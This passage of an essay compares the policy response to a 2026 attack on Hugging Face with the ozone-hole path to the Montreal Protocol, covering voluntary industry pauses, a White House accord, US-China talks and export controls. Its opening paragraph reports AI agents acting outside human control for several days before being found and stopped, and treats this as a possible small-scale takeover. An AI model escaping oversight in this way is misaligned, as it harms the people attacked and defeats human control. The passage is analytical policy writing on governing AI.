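The table makes AI look further along than ozone was, because an AI system has already harmed someone outside the laboratory, but that harm matches the warnings less closely than the ozone hole did. The ozone hole was an early and severe case of what Molina and Rowland had warned about, the destruction of ozone by chlorine. The attack on Hugging Face is only partly a case of what people fear from superintelligence, because the agents acted outside human control for several days but people then found and stopped them. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can treat the attack as a failure of computer security, with lessons for whoever runs such exercises, while someone who expects a takeover can treat it as a small version of one. More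 details about the attack will not settle this disagreement, because it is about systems that do not exist yet.

The response so far has been quick and mostly voluntary. Companies paused some of their own training and testing. In September, according to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". World leaders then spoke at the United Nations about reining in the race to build superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation urgently required practical solutions.

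At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The United States and China also announced talks on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

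Some governments had already taken binding measures. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, though Druzin and his colleagues complain that it does not directly address extinction. According to Miotti in Persuasion, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models because of what the models could do in a cyberattack. These rules are national or regional, as the spray-can bans were. They show that governments will restrict a very profitable AI product when they think their own security is at stake, which is a different motive from protecting everyone.

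The White House accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British paper on the ozone hole, and for most of that time the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted deep cuts. The events of 2026 are therefore too recent to show whether a warning shot leads to limits on AI.

Governments' international agreements on AI so far look more like the conventions that followed Chernobyl, or the research and information clauses of the Vienna Convention, than like the Montreal Protocol. Even the Vienna conference set a target date for a protocol, but neither the White House accord nor the announcement of talks between the United States and China sets a date for agreeing on binding limits.
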